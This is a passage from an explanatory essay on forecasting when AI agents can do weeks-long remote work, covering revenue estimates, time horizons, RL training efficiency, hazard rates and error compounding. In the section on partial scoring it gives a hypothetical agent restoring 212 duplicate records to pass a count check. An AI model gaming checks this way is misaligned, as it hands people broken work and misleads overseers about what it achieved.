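Erdil based his choice of 20 years mainly on revenue. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its average rate, it would reach that amount in seven or eight years, but he thought such growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. He gave only about a 10% chance that AI research would speed up tenfold without much more hardware, the kind of acceleration *AI 2027* depends on. He also noted that the AI industry earned roughly $10,000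 a year per high-end chip, about the same as the world's output per person, so AI was not yet turning compute into economic value much better than people do.

Revenue is an indirect guide to what agents can do over two weeks, because it includes sales of simple chatbots. But it counts only work that somebody found worth paying for.

### Why short tasks remain unautomated

By spring 2025 the best agents had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's tests, meaning that they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho (2025) asked why people still wrote their own emails, when most emails take much less than an hour.

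The title resembles "t-AGI", a term *Clarifying and predicting AGI* uses for a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A ten-minute AGI would have to beat most experts at most kinds of ten-minute task, whereas an agent with a ten-minute time horizon only has to succeed half the time, on tasks that come mostly from software.

Ho thought this narrow range of tasks was probably the most important part of the answer. Besiroglu had pointed out that a similar measurement based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s a time horizon of hours or days. Agents could also do worse than expected from their time horizons. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, people completed 73% of the tasks and took a median of about two minutes per task. The best AI systems scored a little over 40%, although their time horizon on METR's tasks was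 about thirty times as long as the OSWorld tasks took people.

Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon further. With the slope *β* = 1 from the earlier example, an agent that has even odds of completing a one-hour task reaches 99% success, or odds of 99 to 1, only on tasks of 60 / 99 minutes, or about 36 seconds. Ho warned that METR has too little data to support estimates at such high success rates. He also pointed out that METR's human testers failed about half of the hour-long tasks. But many gave up because they were bored or because the pay scheme rewarded moving on, so their failures don't show that they couldn't do the tasks.

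The remaining obstacle is that real tasks are connected to one another. Ho went through emails he had received. To answer one about a possible job, an agent would have to know whether he wanted the job and when he was free to talk. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it would have to know what he and the other person had said. It is simple to give an agent access to a calendar, but giving it every conversation in an office would mean recording them all, which raises problems of privacy, security and habit.

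A new employee lacks this context too, but picks it up by asking colleagues and watching what happens. Agents therefore lack both access, which employers could give them, and the ability to learn on the job.

For the same reason, Ho rejected the idea that agents could take over the economy by splitting all work into tiny tasks. An agent could do every step of the museum's migration correctly while following a decision about dates that was wrong from the second day.

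Todd, in *The most important graph in AI right now*, gives a more hopeful answer to the same puzzle. He argues that hour-long horizons were never going to automate much valuable work, because most of it is messy and lasts for days or weeks, and that the growth in time horizons suggests this is about to change. But the emails in Ho's essay are short. Longer horizons on self-contained tasks would help with them only if the same training also taught agents to find out what they haven't been told. Ho accepts METR's evidence of exponential improvement on the kinds of task in software benchmarks, but doubts that it shows how soon agents will do other kinds.

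### Where the group differs

Erdil and Besiroglu soon put more weight on data than on compute. At the end of May, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) asked in *How to fully automate software engineering* why models trained with RL did well on practised tasks and poorly on others. They called this "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem", and compared it to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. They proposed training models first on records of professionals at work and then with RL in simulated workplaces that have realistic software, several colleagues, and customers who don't know exactly what they want. They expected general agency to emerge as these environments became richer and more varied, much as general language ability had emerged from pretraining. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 is trained in nearly the same way.

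The recipe is hard to reconcile with Besiroglu's estimate that each new ability takes three orders of magnitude more compute. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) proposed increasing RL about a thousandfold from the level used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. That is three orders of magnitude, but RL had started so small that the increase would only bring it up to the compute companies already used for pretraining. If such a run produced the next ability, it would use far less of the remaining growth in compute than his estimate implied. The three doubted that it would fully do so, however. They expected agents that could complete very complex software projects from precise specifications, but not necessarily ones that could manage people or make plans outside software.

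Erdil also changed his view of programming. In December 2024 he listed software engineering among the jobs AI would automate early. In the May 2025 essay he predicted that it might be both one of the first white-collar jobs to be automated and one of the last. AI would soon write most code, but engineers also decide what to build, plan it and coordinate with other teams, and an AI that could do all of that could do almost any job at a computer. The AI Futures Project uses a lower bar, the point at which a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so some of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their different definitions.

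Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that Barnett expected full automation in 10 to 20 years and his two co-founders expected it in 20 to 30.

Patel, an investor in Mechanize, questioned the value of building training environments in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He noted that AI companies were paying suppliers for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. Mechanize's founders had given a possible answer in May, when they wrote that RL in much better environments was the most plausible way to teach models to learn on the job. The custom environments would then be a temporary expense, but this works only if practice in simulated offices makes a model better at learning in offices it has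 never seen.

Erdil and Besiroglu have built their company, Mechanize, on the 2025 case's claim about data. Mechanize sells RL environments to the leading AI companies, beginning with software engineering, and its stated long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. The business does not depend on the figure of three orders of magnitude per ability or on a date in the 2040s, so it is not evidence that they still hold to either.

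Epoch's staff have continued with the question that Ho raised, without relying on evolution or the computing power of brains. In February 2026, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham examined benchmarks made from economically valuable digital work. According to Epoch AI's summary, progress on these benchmarks will go along with economic usefulness, but the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. The same month, another Epoch researcher tried to hand parts of his own job to agents, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes. 80,000 Hours counts the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

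## Whether more training can reach tasks that last days

Mechanize's founders and the AI Futures Project both expect companies to train agents by letting them practise long jobs in realistic simulations. They disagree about how capable agents will become this way with the computing power available. That depends on how much a model learns from each attempt, and on how many jobs it has to practise before it can do one it has never seen.

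### From a score to a better agent

To train an agent on the museum's migration, a developer might start 60 copies of a model, each with the same instructions and its own copy of the old database. Each copy of the model works until it reports that the job is finished. The copies take different steps because a model chooses each token partly at random. A grading program then compares each new database with a correct one and scores it 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong.

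The training program has to turn those scores into changes in the model. A simple way, close to the one DeepSeek used for R1, is to compare each attempt with the group's average. If 5 of the 60 attempts succeed, the average is 0.083. Each success earns a credit of 1 − 0.083 = 0.917, and each failure a credit of −0.083. The program then changes the model's internal numbers, *θ*, in proportion to

$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

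Here *rᵢ* is the score of attempt *i*, *r̄* is the average score, *s* is everything the model had seen by step *t*, and *a* is the token it chose at that step. The last part is the direction to move *θ* to make *a* more likely given *s*. The update makes every token in a successful attempt a little more likely and every token in a failed one a little less likely. If all 60 attempts fail, all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing.

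The formula gives the same credit to every action in an attempt. Suppose a copy merges records by email address, spends a day undoing the damage, and then succeeds by matching names and birth dates. The bad merge gets 0.917, the same as the matching that worked. Bad merges turn up more often in failures than in successes, so the misplaced credit averages out, but only over many attempts.

### What length does to training

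A company with 10 billion tokens for practice could use them on short attempts of 10,000 tokens each or long attempts of 10 million each.

| | 10,000 tokens per attempt | 10 million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, each with one score | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Different tasks, at 50 attempts per task | 20,000 | 20 |
| Most information in pass-or-fail scores | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
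| Duration of an attempt at 100 tokens a second | under 2 minutes | about 28 hours |

(A bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.)

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made this kind of comparison in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model learns from every token. A token can convey about 16 bits, but a model that already predicts text well gains less from each one, so Ord estimated the new information at about 3 bits per token for most of training. At that rate, 10 billion tokens of pretraining provide 30 billion bits, 30 million times as much as the thousand long attempts.

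Early reasoning models typically used 10,000 tokens per attempt. For harder tasks, Ord used METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, in which o3 had even odds of success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and Ord guessed that about a million output tokens would be enough. At a million tokens per hour and a half of human work, the museum's 80-hour job would take 53 million tokens, over a hundred times the 480,000 implied by Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute. The long attempts in the table may therefore be too short for two weeks' work.

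A pass-or-fail score carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. With a chance of success *p*, the average information is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An agent that already succeeds 98% of the time gets 0.14 bits of information from each attempt. A thousand long attempts would contain only about 20 failures to learn from, so it is expensive to train an agent to the reliability that much remote work requires.

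Assigning credit is also harder in long jobs, which involve many choices that each matter a little. Suppose that checking a sample of merged records by hand raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. To distinguish that from luck, at the usual threshold of two standard errors, a company would need about 20,000 attempts with the check and 20,000 without it. That is feasible with a million attempts at a short task, but not with a thousand attempts at a long one.

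More chips let a company run more attempts at once, but they don't make a single attempt much faster. If the model has to finish one round of attempts before it learns from them, 100 rounds of the long task take almost four months, compared with less than three hours for the short one. Companies can shorten this time by updating the model while slower attempts are still running, but those attempts then come from an out-of-date version of the model.

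For many jobs the score is also slow to arrive or doesn't exist. A program can compare the museum's records with a correct database only if somebody has already made one. The membership manager, or a simulation of one, would have to judge whether lapsed life members were handled satisfactorily. Even where a score exists, an agent that practises on month-long jobs gets only one bit of information from each, which the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, quoted by Ord, called "a slow way to make progress".

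Ord warned against reading too much into these ratios, which compare the most a model could learn rather than what it does learn. Much of the information in pretraining is also nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is almost always useful. And RL had produced large improvements in mathematics and programming within a year, despite a supposed disadvantage of thousands to one.

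### Getting more from each attempt

A developer can score parts of the job separately. Twenty checks on the museum's new database, such as whether any duplicates remain and whether married couples still have separate records, could provide up to 20 bits per attempt. Ord accepted that partial credit might help, but doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Training on partial scores can also teach an agent to take shortcuts. If one of the checks compares the total with the finance department's count, an agent whose database is 212 records short can pass by restoring 212 duplicates.

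Another model could read the record of an attempt and score each decision. With a thousand decisions per attempt, the thousand long attempts would supply a million scores, as many as the short ones. The grader also has hindsight, so although merging on email addresses looked sensible on the third day, a grader that has read about the couples can mark it down. The grader helps much less with mistakes that nobody discovers, because the record then looks like that of a good attempt.

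Training can also start partway through a task. A developer could save the museum's files as they stood on the eighth day, with the total already wrong, and run thousands of short attempts from there. The agent would get plenty of practice at tracing old errors, but it wouldn't learn to choose a date format on the second day with the eighth day's work in mind, because the saved files would already have one.

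The last remedy is to start from a better model. If an agent succeeds at a long task once in 1,000 attempts, the whole budget in the table yields about one success. If better pretraining raises that rate to one in ten, the same budget yields about 100. RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces, so a modest improvement in the starting model can make it affordable to train on a task that was previously too expensive. This is the strongest reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate from the cost of long attempts today.

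### Whether short practice carries over

All these remedies reduce the resources needed for practice on long tasks. Lifland argues that noticing errors is a general skill, which implies that short tasks teach most of the same skills as long ones. If so, an agent needs little practice on long tasks.

Ord found the history of RL discouraging on this point. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari system would apply what it learned in one game to others, but training on one game usually interfered with learning the next. Its Go program could beat any human at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Ord hypothesised that RL makes a model very good at what it practises, while the breadth of language models comes from pretraining, which covers thousands of subjects that nobody set out to teach. He expected models to gain fewer unplanned abilities as companies rely more on RL.

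But those programs had little to draw on except their game. A language model already has a great deal of knowledge when it starts its first RL task, including what a database is and why a museum would want one, so it can relate what it learns there to much more than those programs could. The Atari results show that RL by itself doesn't produce generality, but they are weaker evidence about how RL affects a model that is already general.

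Mechanize's founders saw the same problem as Ord. In their June 2025 essay proposing a thousandfold increase in RL, Barnett and colleagues wrote that RL on narrow tasks produced abilities that deteriorated quickly outside the situations a model had practised. They attributed this to training in too few environments. Before GPT-3, developers had to tune a language model separately for each use. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples, and the founders expected RL across thousands of varied environments to bring a similar change. If they are right, the Atari system failed to generalise because it was trained on too few tasks.

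Results in software suggest that skill carries over to longer tasks of the same kind. Redwood Research found that agents can often complete programming projects that would take people months, if the result is easy to check. At the token rate that Ord assumed for o3, a single attempt at a month's work, or 160 hours, would take over 100 million tokens, so these agents probably trained mainly on shorter tasks and extended what they had learned. But AI companies seldom publish the length of their training tasks, and newer agents may need fewer tokens.

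This is much weaker evidence about work outside software. A code project keeps a record of what has happened, and its tests catch errors soon after they are made, so a month of programming can resemble many hours of programming in a row. A month of running a membership office is harder to divide into short tasks. To test whether training on short tasks is enough for both kinds of work, a developer could train one agent only on tasks of under an hour and another, with the same number of tokens, on a mixture that includes week-long jobs. Both would then attempt unfamiliar week-long jobs, in software and elsewhere. If the first agent did nearly as well as the second at everything, the expense of training on long attempts would hardly matter. If it kept up only in software, the case that agents will soon do remote work would depend on automating AI research first.

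### Ten thousand years of practice

Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much material such training would take. They began with DeepSeek-R1, which learned from roughly 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours to do them all, or about six years without stopping. R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. An RL run as large as the pretraining runs of 2025 would use about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many, so it would need about

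$$6\ \text{years}\times\frac{6\times10^{26}}{6\times10^{23}}=6{,}000\ \text{years}$$

of tasks, measured by how long people would take to do them. They rounded this to 10,000 years, because they were confident only of the order of magnitude. It is about as much human effort as went into the game *Grand Theft Auto V* or Windows Server 2008.

The six years count every hour of the day and night. Counted the same way, 10,000 years equal about 44,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. That would be enough time for a billion five-minute maths problems, or for about 1.1 million different jobs as long as the museum's.

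The calculation assumes that a future model would attempt each task about as many times as R1 did. A company that let its model try each task four times as often would need a quarter as many tasks, but would lose some of the variety that the founders thought essential. More importantly, 10,000 years is the amount of practice that would use up a pretraining-sized budget, not an estimate of how much an agent needs before it can do two weeks' work. Nobody has a learning curve for estimating that amount, so a company could build the whole collection and find it far larger or far smaller than necessary.

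To build so many tasks, the founders proposed "replication training", in which an agent gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. The result can be scored automatically by comparing its behavior with the original's, and the internet has plenty of software to copy. Some of these programs would take a person months to replicate. An agent would have to follow instructions exactly, recover from its own mistakes and keep working when the program only looks finished, all of which are skills it needs for long tasks.

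Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that good tests are laborious to write and that programmers are rarely asked for an exact copy of something that exists. Replication also removes the gaps in the instructions that made the museum job messy. A complete specification would include whether lapsed life members still get a letter, so an agent would never have to notice that this detail was missing. The founders expected such training to lead to another method before it led to full automation.

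### Whether RL gives a single boost

RL began as a very small part of training, so companies could increase it much faster than their total computing power. When RL takes a thousandth of a company's training compute, increasing it tenfold adds less than 1% to the total. Once RL takes half, another tenfold increase multiplies the company's training compute by 5.5. If total compute grows threefold a year, RL will from then on take more than six years to grow another thousandfold. Some forecasters therefore concluded in early 2026 that agents had received a one-time boost, and that growth in their time horizons would slow to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027.

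Ord had already argued that the returns from extra RL were poor. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to compare extra RL with extra inference, which means letting a finished model think for longer. Developers typically had to use 10,000 times more RL to match the gain from 100 times more inference. He combined this with estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference is worth about a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the step between numbered GPT models up to GPT-4. A step of that size would therefore take a millionfold increase in RL.

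Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord had very little data on how RL scales, and noted that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. An agent whose reasoning is expensive this year may be cheap to run next year, so Ord's ratio describes one group of models better than it predicts what companies will be able to afford.

RL had still produced large gains by then. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from RL. For comparison, the best models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index have been rising by about 17 points a year.

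In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research looked for a large jump from the growth of RL and found none. Over the next seven months the record on the index rose steadily, from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, according to scores listed by Epoch AI. No new model beat the previous record by more than three points. The overall pace was about 15 points a year, which is hard to distinguish from the long-run trend because a single score is uncertain by about two points. Up to March, Greenblatt's finding held up and there was no clear sign of the predicted slowdown.

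The blogger nostalgebraist gave a different version of the argument in a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. They pointed out that the best models' scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that OpenAI's models accounted for the change. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's speedup to coding agents, which had begun to help with AI development, but nostalgebraist suspected it happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale RL a year after OpenAI did.

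If so, each company's progress sped up once, and OpenAI's stayed faster afterward. If RL had provided only a single boost, scores should have jumped and then gone back to rising at the old rate. The lasting increase in speed that nostalgebraist describes supports short timelines more than a one-time jump would.

Better pretraining may also have hidden the slowdown. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly in early 2026, just when RL was expected to run short of room to grow. If returns from RL fell as predicted but pretraining made up the difference, a score for overall capability would not show the drop.

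### What better pretraining adds

The evidence for that improvement comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. He regards most other methods, including RL, as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. A program shows the model a passage, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

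$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n$$

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. The three models' losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

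The passages came from OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Part of this may be OpenAI catching up on pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, so nearly all its progress in those years came from RL and other later training. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research within a few months. If that is right, loss should soon fall more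 slowly again. Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact, because recent models train on more code and OpenAI's test consists of code. But Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found much the same results among openly available models whether the test used code, web pages or other text.

A lower loss is good evidence that a model has more knowledge and better judgement about what comes next. It says little directly about long-horizon agency, because the measure averages over every token and very few tokens depend on something that happened days earlier. Suppose that one token in 10,000 does, and that a new model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 1% to 90%. It has learned to connect the eighth day of a job with the second, and its loss falls by

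$$\frac{\ln(0.90/0.01)}{10{,}000}\approx 0.00045$$

At its 2026 pace, OpenAI's loss fell by that much in about a day. The loss curve would look the same whether or not a model gained this ability.

Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns afterwards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the RL stage. Ivanov estimated how much progress loss misses, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, while the best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction, though the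 share may differ for the leading companies' private models.

The break in OpenAI's loss didn't produce a matching break in capability either, as neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own departed from its trend in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation from METR's researchers. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that this skill can improve test results while loss hardly changes. RL, unlike pretraining, directly trains this skill, which an agent on a two-week job needs because its ten-millionth token has to be as useful as its thousandth.

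Pretraining can still help agents indirectly, by raising the share of first attempts that succeed and so giving RL more successes to learn from. Even authors who expect advanced AI soon are unsure how much more of this help agents need. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough, and that training them further could produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently.

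Gains in pretraining have depended heavily on the training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public text from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, so the experiment didn't measure performance on long tasks. But if data matters as much for agents, companies will get more from detailed records of people doing weeks of work than from larger training runs on the text they already have.

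## Whether agents stay on course over long runs

However a company trains its agents, a two-week job gives them many more chances to go wrong than an hour's work does. Suppose that an agent takes each step correctly with probability *p*, that its errors are independent of one another, and that it never repairs one. It gets through *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*, which falls to 50% when

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

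If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. If the museum's migration took 5,000 steps, the agent would need to average no more than about one error per 7,200 steps to have a 50% chance of finishing.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk and wrote on one slide that today's kind of language model is doomed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that once accuracy is high, a tiny improvement greatly lengthens the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99.86% to 99.93% doubles the horizon from about 500 steps to about 1,000, but barely changes the score on a test of single steps. Time horizons can therefore grow exponentially while scores on short tests seem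 to level off.

Both readings leave out an agent's ability to fix its own mistakes. An agent with 99% accuracy that notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors does as well as one with 99.9% accuracy that fixes none. The museum's engineer mistakenly merged the records of married couples on the third day and still finished the job. So an agent's success over two weeks depends as much on whether it notices and fixes its mistakes as on how often it makes them.

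### Agents with a half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's results, using time instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing, called the hazard, for every minute the task would take a person. A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

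The model also fixes the horizon at every other success rate. For 80% it is

$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

times the 50% horizon, or about a third. For 99% it is about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, as METR had found, an agent would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter rather than the predicted third, but the measurements were noisy enough to be consistent with either. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

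People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord put the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of an hour and a half, so the prediction should be about 0.4%. People may be better than agents at repairing failed subtasks. The testers also differed in ability, as Ord pointed out, and the best may account for most of the successes on long tasks.

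Newer agents fit the model less well. The figures below come from METR's larger 2026 task set, after METR corrected an error that had made its fitted curves slightly too shallow.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 1 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 3 h 52 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 1 h 50 min |
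| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 53 min |

GPT-5's 80% horizon is 15% of its 50% horizon, and Opus 4.6's is only 10%. An employer who needs reliable work should therefore expect less from these agents than their 50% horizons suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro has half the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, yet it can take on longer tasks at 80% reliability. But when an agent's success rate starts falling early and falls slowly, the agent is more likely to succeed at very long tasks than one with the same 50% horizon and a steeper decline.

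### Whether the hazard falls during a task

One explanation is that agents are most likely to fail early in a task, and that those still on track after an hour are fairly safe. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's model:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here *S* is the chance of success at a task of length *t*, and *λ* sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found values of *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), where he took 0.6 as typical for AI agents.

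The value of *k* makes a large difference for work lasting weeks. The museum's 80-hour job is 20 times as long as the 50% horizon of an agent that can work for four hours, so that agent's chance of completing it is 2 to the power of −20*ᵏ*. That chance is about one in a million with a constant hazard (*k* = 1), 1.5% with *k* at 0.6, and 12% with the human value of 0.37.

Hamilton found that more capable models had lower hazards overall, but their values of *k* were no closer to the human one. If that holds up, scaling makes agents less likely to fail, but it doesn't make the way their risk of failure changes during a task more like a human's. Hamilton warned that the estimates rest on limited data, and that METR's logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic, and the data don't show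 which curve is right.

A more basic problem, which Ord had mentioned in a 2025 footnote, is that averaging over easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard appear to fall. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and the other half are hard, with a 90% chance. The agent succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks. At two hours it succeeds at 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, for an average of 41%. From the averages alone, the agent appears to have a 50% chance of failing in the first hour and an 18% chance in the second. The hazard is constant on every task, but the average falls because the agent fails most of the hard tasks in the first hour, leaving mainly easy ones in the second.

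*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that a mixture of this kind can produce any of METR's curves on which the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which includes the curves of three of the four agents in the table. METR's tasks do differ a great deal, since GPT-5 always passed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so human time can be a poor guide to an agent's risk of failure.

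Zhao's remedy is to look at repeated runs of the same task. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time, and a single run of a two-hour task also succeeds 41% of the time. The two rates match for any mixture of constant hazards, as long as the mixture is the same at both lengths. Two one-hour runs would both succeed less often than a single two-hour run if the hazard fell during a task, and more often if it rose.

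In METR's data the double successes were, if anything, too common. No agent's results clearly pointed to a falling hazard. Runs launched at different times pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the most capable agents in METR's older task set, and for three of five in the newer set. But when Zhao kept only the newer tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten leading agents showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If two-hour tasks are more than twice as difficult for AI, the data would look the same as if errors were accumulating.

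Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from errors in estimating task length rather than from the agents. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of its guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true value. Such errors flatten the curve of success rate against task length. A rough correction cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes, which takes the 80% horizon from 10% to 17% of the 50% horizon. Failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve and widen the gap.

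METR's curves can't show whether agents recover from mistakes over a long run. Zhao proposes stopping the same task at several points, running it repeatedly to each one, and planting errors along the way to see whether the agent fixes them.

### What agents do after a mistake

Sinha and colleagues had already planted errors in a task simple enough for them to count every step. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The instructions supplied the plan and all the knowledge the task required.

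All but the smallest models in the first experiment were nearly perfect at the first step. But the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A model that got about 95.5% of steps right throughout would make a mistake within 15 turns in half its runs. Qwen3 started out more accurate than that, so its accuracy must have fallen. Larger models kept going for longer, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking over the range tested. This gives some support to scaling, since the larger models had nothing to gain here from knowing more.

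To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers. When every earlier answer was correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the record had little effect on their accuracy. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the same models made, and making models larger did not fix this. The cause may be that models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

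The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggested that RL had trained these models to get the right result, not just to continue the text. They also noticed that the models didn't refer to their earlier answers while reasoning. For models without reasoning, deleting the history helped, but asking them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

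Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably add more than about half a dozen numbers, while its reasoning version, R1, could add over 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one error in every 9,800 additions.

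An agent with a computer would write a short program to do these sums, and another to merge 40,000 membership records. The experiment is more relevant to steps that a program can't do, such as deciding which records belong to the same person. It also counted a run as a failure from its first mistake, so it measured how often models make mistakes and whether one mistake leads to another, but not whether they can find and undo an earlier one. The earlier comparison of failed runs by Kwa's team suggests that agents have improved at changing course, since o1 repeated useless actions far less often than GPT-4 did. Kwa and colleagues added that agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

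### Remembering the job

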